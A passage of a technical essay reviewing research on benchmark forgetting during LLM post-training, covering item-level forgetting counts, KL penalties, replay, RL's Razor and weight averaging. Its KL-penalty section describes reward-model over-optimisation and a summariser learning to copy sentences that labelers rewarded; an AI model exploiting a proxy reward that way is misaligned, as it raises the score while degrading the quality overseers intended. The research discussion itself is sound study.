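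OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their models on HellaSwag. InstructGPT's few-shot score fell by about three points with plain PPO, while the scores of Anthropic's large models did not fall. The choice of tests can't explain this difference. The supervised stage might, since OpenAI's comparison model trained only on demonstrations scored even lower than the PPO model. One benchmark is weak evidence, though, and neither paper isolates the cause.

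The most likely explanation is that InstructGPT's recipe did somewhat more damage and that its tests were also better at detecting it. Anthropic's results are good evidence that RLHF need not lower a large model's scores on multiple-choice tests. Anthropic did not test translation or copying an answer out of a document, so its results are weak evidence about those tasks. An average score is also a poor guardrail for the ability to answer trivia questions, because it can rise while the TriviaQA score falls.

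### Counting answers one by one

The same thing can happen inside a single benchmark. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before post-training and 720 afterwards. A guardrail on the average passes it with two points to spare. The answers may have changed like this:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 620 | 80 |
| Wrong before training | 100 | 200 |

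The model has lost 80 correct answers and gained 100. It now gets wrong more than a tenth of the questions it used to get right, but the average score reflects only the net gain of 20.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, made this kind of count for almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks. They argue that pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable, so remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another. This holds for facts but is less convincing for skills, because someone who wants a model to subtract does not care which of two similar subtractions appears in the test. If 80 subtractions go from right to wrong and 100 go from wrong to right, the average score may be the better summary.

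Multiple-choice tests add a complication, since a model can get a question right by luck and miss it the next time without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among k options. With four options, three guesses in four are wrong. The 300 wrong answers before training therefore imply 400 guesses, of which 100 were lucky, and only 600 answers that the model really knew. They estimate the share of questions lost by chance as:

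chance losses = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

In the example this is 0.3 / 3 × 0.28, or 0.028, which is 28 questions. The formula for chance gains gives the same number. Subtracting 28 from each count leaves 52 real losses and 72 real gains, and the difference is still 20.

This correction is probably too small. It assumes that a lucky guess turns wrong at the model's overall error rate, here 28%. But the model guesses on hard questions, and if it has to guess again, it will miss three quarters of them. If the model forgot nothing and learned just enough to reach 720, it would guess on about 373 questions both times. If those guesses were independent, about 70 would go from right to wrong, so luck could account for nearly all of the 80 losses.

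Real models' guesses vary less than this, because models often repeat the same mistake. INTELLECT-2, one of the models that Harmon and colleagues tested, seems to have barely changed during its training. After the correction it had lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%, so the background level of flipped answers can be low for a strong 32B model. Weaker models guess more, so their level may be higher. A developer can measure it directly by running the unchanged model twice and counting how many answers flip.

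### Losses at each stage of training

The table shows some of the overall results from Harmon and colleagues, corrected for guessing. Each row compares a model after a stage of training with the same model before that stage.

| Training | Model | Lost (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
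| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
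| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Most of the losses are between 4% and 13%, which Harmon and colleagues call low to moderate. Earlier research had led them to expect larger losses. Larger models usually lost less. Instruction tuning and reasoning training generally gained more answers than they lost, while further pretraining on code or mathematics tended to lose more than it gained. Averaging a model's weights from before and after training did not reliably reduce the losses.

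Llama 3.1 8B is the best example of how a developer who looks only at the overall score can miss a large drop in one category. Its losses and gains after instruction tuning almost cancel overall. In mathematics it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%, but in the category labelled "culture" it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%. That category contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so its results are weak evidence about culture in general. Separate guardrails for each category would have detected the combined drop on these two tasks, but would also have raised more false alarms, because scores on smaller groups of questions are noisier.

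Formatting problems may explain most of the worst losses in the study. Some models trained heavily on code put their answers inside Python programs, where the grading software had trouble finding them. Others gave a number when the test required the letter next to it. Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct, which lost 21.4%, sometimes produced random text in several languages. The base models also had an advantage because they were given solved examples that showed the format, while the trained models got only instructions. Counting item by item shows which answers changed, but it doesn't distinguish a forgotten fact from a correct answer in the wrong format.

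### Knowledge that comes back

A model can also fail to produce a fact that its parameters still hold, which researchers call spurious forgetting. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, cite earlier work in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, brought back abilities that had seemed lost. They then produced a case in which the lost facts came back without any help.

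They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on invented biographies. The possible answers to each question were split in half between the people in set A and the people in set B, so if someone in A came from Boston, nobody in B did. The team then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. As training continued, recall of A partly returned, although nobody from A appeared again, and then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A declined slowly without collapsing.

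The scores from which the model picks its next word show why. For one person in A, Boston might score 10, while the best other city from A's half scores 6 and the best from B's half scores 5. Early in training, the model learns that answers now come from B's half, which might add 7 points to B's cities for everybody. A city from B now beats Boston by 12 to 10, but Boston still outscores every other city in A's half, so the model has kept what it knew about this person.

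Palit and colleagues split the change in each old fact's scores into two parts:

change for fact a = shift common to all old facts + change specific to a

Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales the model's internal vectors to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large common shift leaves less room for the information that distinguishes one person from another. This does no harm while the model's guesses about the new people are wrong anyway. Once the model has learned about them, the shift interferes with telling them apart, so training reduces it and the old facts reappear.

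The team also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on facts it could already recall. Training on invented people with randomly assigned answers produced the same collapse and recovery. Training on real products and their manufacturers produced a collapse without a recovery, probably because the kind of product gives some information about the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. In both cases, removing a single direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts but lowered recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction did not bring back the old facts.

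This result comes from one pretrained model with a billion parameters, learning facts by next-token training. Palit and colleagues expect the recovery to be weaker on real data. InstructGPT's scores would not necessarily have recovered if OpenAI had trained longer, and in its longer runs with the 1.3B-parameter model, they kept falling.

The timing of a benchmark test affects how well it works as a guardrail. An average score taken at the bottom of a collapse exaggerates the permanent damage, and a developer might discard a checkpoint that a little more training would have repaired. If the developer waits until scores recover, the average misses slow erosion when the losses are small or offset by gains elsewhere. A developer who sees a drop can add solved examples to the prompt, or briefly retrain a copy on a few old questions and test it on others. If the score returns quickly, the knowledge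 was probably still there, although people using the unrepaired model still lose the benefit of it.

### Losses inside a rising average

Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting even when the training problems never change. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) call this forgetting "endogenous" because its cause lies inside the training process. The algorithm they studied has the model write several answers to each problem and rewards those that beat the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. As the model changes, it learns from a different subset of the problems and from different answers.

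This can permanently erase an ability. A model that has become slightly worse at a problem may still solve it occasionally, and training can reinforce those successes. Once it stops solving the problem at all, every answer in the group is wrong and the algorithm has no success to reinforce.

The usual measure here is pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Shen and colleagues record each problem's best pass@1 so far and split the average change into two parts:

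net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss

The attained gain is the average rise from each problem's starting score to its best score. The unrecovered loss is the average fall from that best score to the current one. Suppose one problem goes from 0.2 to 0.9 and another from 0.8 to 0.3. Average pass@1 rises only from 0.50 to 0.60, because an unrecovered loss of 0.25 offsets most of the attained gain of 0.35.

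To test whether the changing stream of answers caused the loss, they saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and fine-tuned one copy of the starting model on them in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject, and a lower final pass@1 in four. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the unrecovered loss was 7.9 points in the original order and 3.6 when shuffled. Since the data were identical, the order must have caused the difference.

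Shuffling isn't possible during live training because the later answers don't exist yet. Instead, Shen and colleagues trained the model again on its earlier successes, with extra weight on problems it seldom solved. This is a form of replay, like OpenAI's use of pretraining text, except that the old material comes from the same run. The table gives the mathematics results for their largest model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Pass@64 is the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts.

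| | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Net gain | Final pass@1 | Final pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 28.2 | 17.5 | 10.7 | 34.4 | 68.8 |
| With replay | 22.1 | 4.5 | 17.6 | 41.3 | 75.5 |

Standard training raised the average by almost 11 points, so a guardrail on pass@1 would not have detected a problem. Yet the model had lost more than half of the improvement it had reached at various points in training. The figure of 17.5 is probably somewhat too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be inflated by chance. But the same bias affects the run with replay, and it is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 points.

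Replay helped most on a set of arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Standard training largely stopped improving the model within 150 steps, as the model forgot solutions and ran out of successes to learn from. The model scored 31.8% on the test puzzles after standard training and 58.6% with replay. Forgetting had kept it from solving problems it might otherwise have solved, a loss that comparing it with the starting model could not have revealed.

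A model may learn a solution during post-training and forget it before the run ends. This is an unrecovered loss but not an alignment tax, because the starting model didn't have the solution. A guardrail that compares only the final model with the starting one can't detect such a loss, even if it checks every question separately. To detect it, the developer has to keep each question's results from the checkpoints in between and sample enough answers at each one to tell a forgotten solution from an unlucky attempt.

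## The KL penalty: why it was added, and why some recipes dropped it

The KL penalty needs only a frozen copy of the model, whereas replay needs old data or at least samples of earlier answers. Researchers were using the penalty to train language models on human preferences well before InstructGPT. They were not trying to protect benchmark scores, and most of their stated reasons had little to do with forgetting.

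### Keeping text natural

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a given style and to summarise articles. It took the KL penalty from work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue.

For the fiction task, labelers picked the continuation that was happiest or most vividly descriptive. They judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty also kept the model near the kind of text the reward model could score reliably, and it discouraged the model from putting nearly all its probability on a few continuations. Ziegler and colleagues did not list preserving the model's other abilities as a purpose of the penalty.

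They tested the trade-off with a reward they knew exactly, the positive-sentiment score from a classifier of Amazon reviews. The further they let the model move from the original, the higher the reward and the less natural the text. Runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences from the original, so in some experiments they set a target divergence and let β vary. β rose by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and fell when it was below. For the happy style, they aimed for 10 nats. At that divergence, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the original, so the penalty still left plenty of room for change.

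The penalty could not correct for the labelers' habits. In summarisation, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The original model already copied sometimes, so the penalty for copying was probably small.

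### Exploiting the reward model

A reward model is only reliable up to a point, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured where that point lies. Over-optimisation means raising a stand-in score so far that the quality it stands for gets worse. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so the researchers replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6B reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

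The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it fitted this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score is 1.00 at a divergence of 1 nat, peaks at 1.36 at about 7 nats, falls to 0.98 at 25 nats, and returns to its starting value of zero at about 55 nats. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

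In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have. Whatever the size of the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy's score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments, but warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Lambert writes the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. InstructGPT's labelers gave poor ratings to models trained without a penalty, but this fits either view, because those models may have moved too far.

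Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model itself on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits their results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

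KL divergence is also an unreliable measure of important changes in a model. Picking the best of 1,000 sampled answers moves the output distribution by only 5.9 nats, and reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for a similar gain. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes add divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

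### What benchmarks can test

Standard benchmarks are a poor test of whether a model's text is natural. Its stories could become gushing and repetitive while it still picked the right endings in HellaSwag, so someone has to read the stories.

To detect over-optimisation, a developer needs a second measure of the quality that the reward stands for, such as new human comparisons or another reward model. According to Lambert, Anthropic did this in 2022 by splitting its preference data in half, training a reward model on each half, and training the language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

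Benchmarks are suited to judging how well the KL penalty serves its later purpose, protecting general abilities. A value of β that suits one purpose may be wrong for another. In OpenAI's sweep for InstructGPT, the highest β still did not fully restore the benchmark scores, and labelers disliked the resulting model.

### Why the prompts matter

InstructGPT's KL penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts. But the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one kind of request also changes its answers to others, though not by the same amount.

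Suppose training adds 2 to the log-odds that an answer opens with a friendly sentence, whatever the prompt. On customers' prompts, where the reference model already opens that way 90% of the time, the rate rises to 98.5%, a divergence of 0.06 nats. On reading questions, where extra words lower the F1 score, the rate rises from 10% to 45%, a divergence of 0.41 nats. The penalty is computed on customers' prompts, so it includes the 0.06 nats but not the much larger change on reading questions.

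Replay avoids this blind spot because it trains on old text directly, but it protects only the abilities that the replayed text exercises.

### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) seems to contradict this argument. It reports that the divergence on the new task's prompts predicts how much a model forgets about everything else.

They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on each of three tasks, which were mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The versions had different settings, and some were trained by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded correct answers and used no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the answers used in supervised fine-tuning came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including HellaSwag,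 MMLU and HumanEval. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old scores, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a lot.

To find out what drove the difference, they built a toy version that they could run hundreds of times. A small network first learned to label pictures of digits and of clothing. It then trained only on digits, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. A single curve relating forgetting to the divergence on digits fit the results of both training methods with an R² of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved gave an R² of at most 0.58. For the language models, which are more relevant to post-training, the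 R² for divergence was 0.71.

The team also used the toy task to test the cause directly. They fine-tuned the network on the always-correct labels closest to its existing predictions. This produced less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so supervised training doesn't have to be destructive if its examples are close to what the model would already output.

A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording X with probability 0.4, correctly in wording Y with probability 0.1, and wrongly otherwise. The nearest distribution that is always right keeps the ratio between the two wordings, giving X 0.8 and Y 0.2, and its divergence from the original is 0.69 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches this nearest solution under idealised conditions,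 which real networks may not meet. Supervised fine-tuning on examples from another model that always used wording Y would push the probability of Y towards 1, which is just as accurate but has a divergence of about 2.3 nats.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Shenfeld and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper as evidence that KL regularisation reduces forgetting. This overstates the evidence, because OpenAI turned to pretraining text after the penalty had failed to repair the benchmark scores, though both papers' results can be right.

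In the language-model runs in *RL's Razor*, the KL divergence varied freely with the training methods and settings, and it was a good indicator of how disruptive a run had been. OpenAI instead tried to hold the divergence down while training against a reward model pushed it up. Under that pressure, a model can stay within a small limit on divergence and still make whatever change earns the most reward, which might be a change of style that ruins its answers on SQuADv2. Limiting the divergence can therefore be a poor way to prevent damage, even if divergence predicts damage well across ordinary runs.

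The tests also differed. Most of the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* are usually multiple-choice, and a change in wording affects multiple-choice scores less than F1 scores on reading tests. The direction of the divergence probably matters less. The penalty averages over the new model's answers and the predictor in *RL's Razor* averages over the original model's, but in the toy task the penalty's direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

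The stronger claim in *RL's Razor*, that the divergence determines forgetting, is harder to reconcile with InstructGPT. If it does, a hundredfold increase in β should have restored the scores almost completely, unless the model still ended up some distance from GPT-3. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

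### Training on the model's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty directly in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They then measured the average drop in score on the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests.

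Reinforcement learning again caused far less forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning on the puzzles raised Llama 3.1 8B's puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its score on the other tests by 36.4. Reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tests. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's conversational replies with GPT-4's, Llama's win rate was 41.6% before training, zero after supervised fine-tuning on the puzzles, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on them.

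These reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the balance of gains and losses hardly changed, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. That exception deserves some weight because instruction following is the closest of the three tasks to what InstructGPT was learning. Even so, the penalty can't be the main reason that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting in these experiments.

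Chen and colleagues attribute reduced forgetting to on-policy data, meaning answers that the model writes itself as it trains. Fine-tuning on answers written once by the starting model still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, fine-tuning matched the usual gains with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than sampling new answers at every step. In *RL's Razor*, on-policy methods likewise preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than methods that used fixed data, whether or not the methods also trained on wrong answers.

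The two teams disagree about how much of the forgetting the divergence explains. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting (an R² of only 0.27). The table gives their figures for Llama 3.2 1B. "Own answers" means fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model, and "larger model's answers" means fine-tuning on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Trained on | Method | Divergence | Average drop on other tests (points) |
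|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Own answers | 52.4 | 6.9 |
| Instruction following | Larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Instruction following | Reinforcement learning | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| General knowledge | Own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| General knowledge | Larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| General knowledge | Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Own answers | 796.7 | 25.3 |
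| Arithmetic puzzles | Larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |

Within each task, reinforcement learning has by far the smallest divergence and the smallest drop, as *RL's Razor* predicts. Between the two kinds of fine-tuning, the prediction fails on general knowledge and on the puzzles, where the larger divergence goes with a slightly smaller drop. The overall correlation probably understates the relationship, because it pools tasks whose divergences differ enormously in scale. Reinforcement learning on the puzzles moved the model 70.6 nats and did no harm, while fine-tuning on instruction following moved it 61.1 nats and lowered its score by 26 points. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so longer answers may account for the difference. A developer could use divergence to compare runs on the same task, but a fixed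 limit for all tasks would make little sense.

Chen and colleagues also simulated the two kinds of training with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Simulated reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one almost unchanged. When they set the target further away, it also caused forgetting.

### Penalising change on old text

A KL penalty doesn't have to use the new task's prompts. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, applied one to old text, which combines the penalty with replay. Their objective was:

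total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replayed text

They compared two versions of the second loss. Plain replay trains the model to predict the next token of the old text, as InstructGPT's pretraining term did. The KL version trains the model to give every candidate next token the same probability it did before fine-tuning. If the original model gave "Paris" 70% and "Lyon" 20% after some phrase, plain replay trains the model to predict whichever word the passage contains, while the KL version trains it to keep both probabilities.

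In a 205-million-parameter model whose training moved from general web text to mathematics, both versions prevented most of the forgetting, and the KL version did slightly better. The difference was much larger for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which the team fine-tuned to write the chip-design language Verilog. Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so the team substituted data from Olmo 3. Plain replay of this data lowered the average score on MMLU and two other question-answering tests by more than fine-tuning without replay did. The KL version almost eliminated the drop.

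Marek and colleagues suggest that plain replay of unfamiliar text gives the model another thing to learn, whereas the KL version only penalizes it for changing. They also had Llama write its own replay text, prompting it with only the token that marks the beginning of a document. The KL version worked as well with this text as with the substitute.

OpenAI had GPT-3's real pretraining data, so it didn't need a substitute. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model usually does, and the KL version looks like the safer choice there. The evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, and only the Verilog experiment used a model with a billion parameters. Plain replay has some support at a larger scale when the old data is available. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which a little replay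 let models of up to 10 billion parameters absorb new text with almost no loss on the old.

Neither version helps a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, far more than is usual for its size. The model could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, whatever value of λ they used.

### Recipes with checkable rewards

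The penalty remains common where a reward model supplies the score. Lambert says most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the risk that the model will exploit the reward model's errors, which was also one of the original reasons for the penalty in 2019.

Some developers also add a next-token loss. Lambert describes a version for DPO that rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability, averaged over the answer's tokens. This resembles InstructGPT's pretraining term but uses preferred answers instead of pretraining text. It therefore keeps those answers probable but does not directly preserve the model's earlier abilities.

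Several recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training models to reason at length, replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. This removes the learned scorer whose mistakes a model could exploit, but *DAPO* gives a different reason for dropping the penalty: a model that learns to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long answers, follows DAPO in omitting the penalty. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm, also with a right-or-wrong reward.

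None of these reasons for keeping or dropping the penalty involves benchmark regressions. DAPO explains why a penalty would get in the way of learning to reason, but a model that has to move far from its starting point might still lose some of its old abilities.

DAPO keeps PPO's limit on how much a token's probability can change in each round, set at a rise of 28% or a fall of 20%, but it doesn't limit the total change over training. If a token's probability rose by the full 28% in each of 20 rounds, it would go from 0.5% to about 70%.

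Experiments on forgetting give DAPO's choice some support, since reinforcement learning without a penalty did little damage in both *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*. But those runs were fairly short, used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and mostly left the models close to where they started. DAPO dropped the penalty because long reasoning training moves a model much further from its starting point, and in Chen and colleagues' simulation, that distance caused the forgetting under reinforcement learning. The penalty was also originally meant, in part, to keep the model's text readable, and a rule that checks only the final answer doesn't do that for the reasoning before it.

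## Weight averaging: treating the benchmark loss as something to optimise

OpenAI checked InstructGPT on benchmarks and looked for a fix after its scores fell. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the drop itself. They reproduced it in a small open model and compared about ten ways of reducing it, judging each by how much of the gain from RLHF was lost.

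### Reproducing the loss

They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, because it takes little compute to train and its pretraining data is public. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the team fine-tuned it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

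The choice of tests followed InstructGPT's. SQuAD and DROP covered reading, and a French-to-English set covered translation. Four multiple-choice tests (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA) were grouped as common sense.

As the reward rose, the reading and translation scores kept falling. Scores on the multiple-choice common-sense tests rose at first and then fell. A developer who ran only those tests early in training would have seen an alignment bonus like the one Anthropic reported.

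Lin and colleagues measured benchmark losses relative to the instruction-tuned model rather than the base model. Their alignment tax therefore excludes damage from supervised fine-tuning, even though that stage seemed to account for most of InstructGPT's zero-shot loss on DROP.

### Averaging two sets of weights

The method that did best needs no extra training. It takes the model's parameters before RLHF (θ₀) and after it (θ), and mixes them:

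θ_avg = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ

If a parameter was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after, α = 0.2 gives 0.52. The same α applies to all the averaged parameters.

Mixing two models' parameters can give a better trade-off than mixing their scores. Suppose that, on the straight line between the two models, the reward follows a parabola that peaks at the RLHF model, and the reading score follows one that peaks at the earlier model. A mixed model with weight α on the RLHF model then keeps 1 − (1 − α)² of the reward gain and α² of the reading loss.

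| α | Share of reward gain kept | Share of reading loss suffered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |

Halfway along, the developer gives up a quarter of the gain and avoids three quarters of the loss. Real networks don't have to behave like this, and the mixed model could just as well be bad at everything.

To compare methods, Lin and colleagues plotted every trained model as a point, with reward on one axis and test score on the other. Varying a method's main setting traces a curve. A point lies on the Pareto front if no other point is higher on one axis without being lower on the other. Averaging has a practical advantage because one finished training run yields the whole curve, while most alternatives need a new run for each setting.

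### How the alternatives compared

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps the model from an earlier round | Rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 of 10 |
| Weight penalties | Charge for moving parameters from their starting values | 0.04 to 1 (absolute change), 0.01 to 0.1 (squared change) |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weight matrices, not the matrices themselves | Ranks (sizes) of 16 to 512 |
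| Distillation | Charges for changes in the model's outputs | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| KL penalty, with PPO | Deducts divergence from the reward | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replay | Mixes in pretraining text | 0.25 to 4 times the RLHF data |

The methods that don't use old data reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward, and averaging gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all of them. A larger KL penalty recovered part of the benchmark loss but lowered the reward much more than averaging did, which fits OpenAI's experience with β. The team didn't test penalties below 0.05 in this comparison because PPO runs with weaker penalties tended to collapse before reaching their best reward.

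Replay came closest to weight averaging, beating it on reading but losing to it on common sense and translation. Even at four times the RLHF data, the replayed text was only 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining set. Lin and colleagues suspect that such a small sample leaves some abilities out. The reading result is consistent with InstructGPT, where OpenAI set the weight of the pretraining text using two reading tests.

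Lin and colleagues did not follow OpenAI's recipe exactly, though. They varied the amount of old text but not its weight in the loss, and they mixed it into supervised training on the winning answers instead of into PPO. Replay might have done better with more tuning.

### Different ratios for different layers

Why should averaging help at all? Lin and colleagues offer a simplified account in which each model relies on n weak clues, any of which may fail, and the two models have m clues in common. If the two tasks have the same set of possible answers, the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with this many clues:

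effective number of clues = 2n² / (n + m)

If two models have 20 clues each and none in common, their average works like a model with 40. If they share all 20, the average still has 20, so averaging gains nothing. Averaging also changes nothing when the tasks have no answers in common, because the extra clues are then no use.

The account describes a one-layer classifier, so it is at most a hint about language models, but it led to a prediction the team could test. Averaging should help most in the layers nearest the input, because they handle basics such as word meanings, which reading tests and helpful conversation both need. The team split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the input block raised both the reward and the test scores, and did the same for models trained with DPO and PPO.

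Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) builds on this by giving each block its own ratio. It chooses the ratios that give the highest reward while keeping their average at a chosen α. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, the team tuned the three ratios to make about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model as probable as possible. HMA improved on plain averaging across all three training methods. Using six or nine blocks instead of three raised the reward but lowered the reading score, probably because the extra ratios made it easier to overfit the reward.

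The team also applied HMA to Zephyr-7B-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-4's own 9.32% of the time, up from 8.10% before HMA. Reading F1 rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23, while the common-sense score barely changed. For a Zephyr model based on Gemma, the win rate rose from 11.3% to 11.5%. The gains are small and come without margins of error, but none of these scores fell.

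Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the benchmark loss without hurting alignment. But their formula then gives the earlier model a weight of 0.8, and it would be surprising if the averaged model kept all the reward. The advice would make more sense if 0.2 were the earlier model's weight, so anyone using the number may want to try both α = 0.2 and α = 0.8.

### When averaging fails

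Harmon and colleagues, who counted forgetting answer by answer, also tried weight averaging and concluded, to their surprise, that it doesn't reliably reduce forgetting. They merged three pairs of 7B models, using mixes with 20% and 80% of the earlier model.

For one pair of models, averaging gave a slightly better score than either parent. After correction for guessing, Qwen2.5 Instruct scored 66.1% on MMLU and OpenThinker, a reasoning model trained from it, scored 60.0%, while a mix with 80% Qwen scored 67.3%. The result was much worse for OpenThinker3, which starts from the same Qwen model. Both parents scored about 67%, but the mix with 20% Qwen scored 24.9% and often repeated words or phrases without ever reaching an answer. Evidently, for some pairs, performance drops between the two parents' weights.

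The third experiment, on coding models, is harder to interpret. The straight-line mixes scored 56.0% and 53.9%, compared with 58.0% for the better parent. Harmon and colleagues describe the parents as Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, but these labels may be wrong. In every category except mathematics, the parents' scores match those the researchers give elsewhere for Qwen2.5-Coder and its instruction-tuned version.

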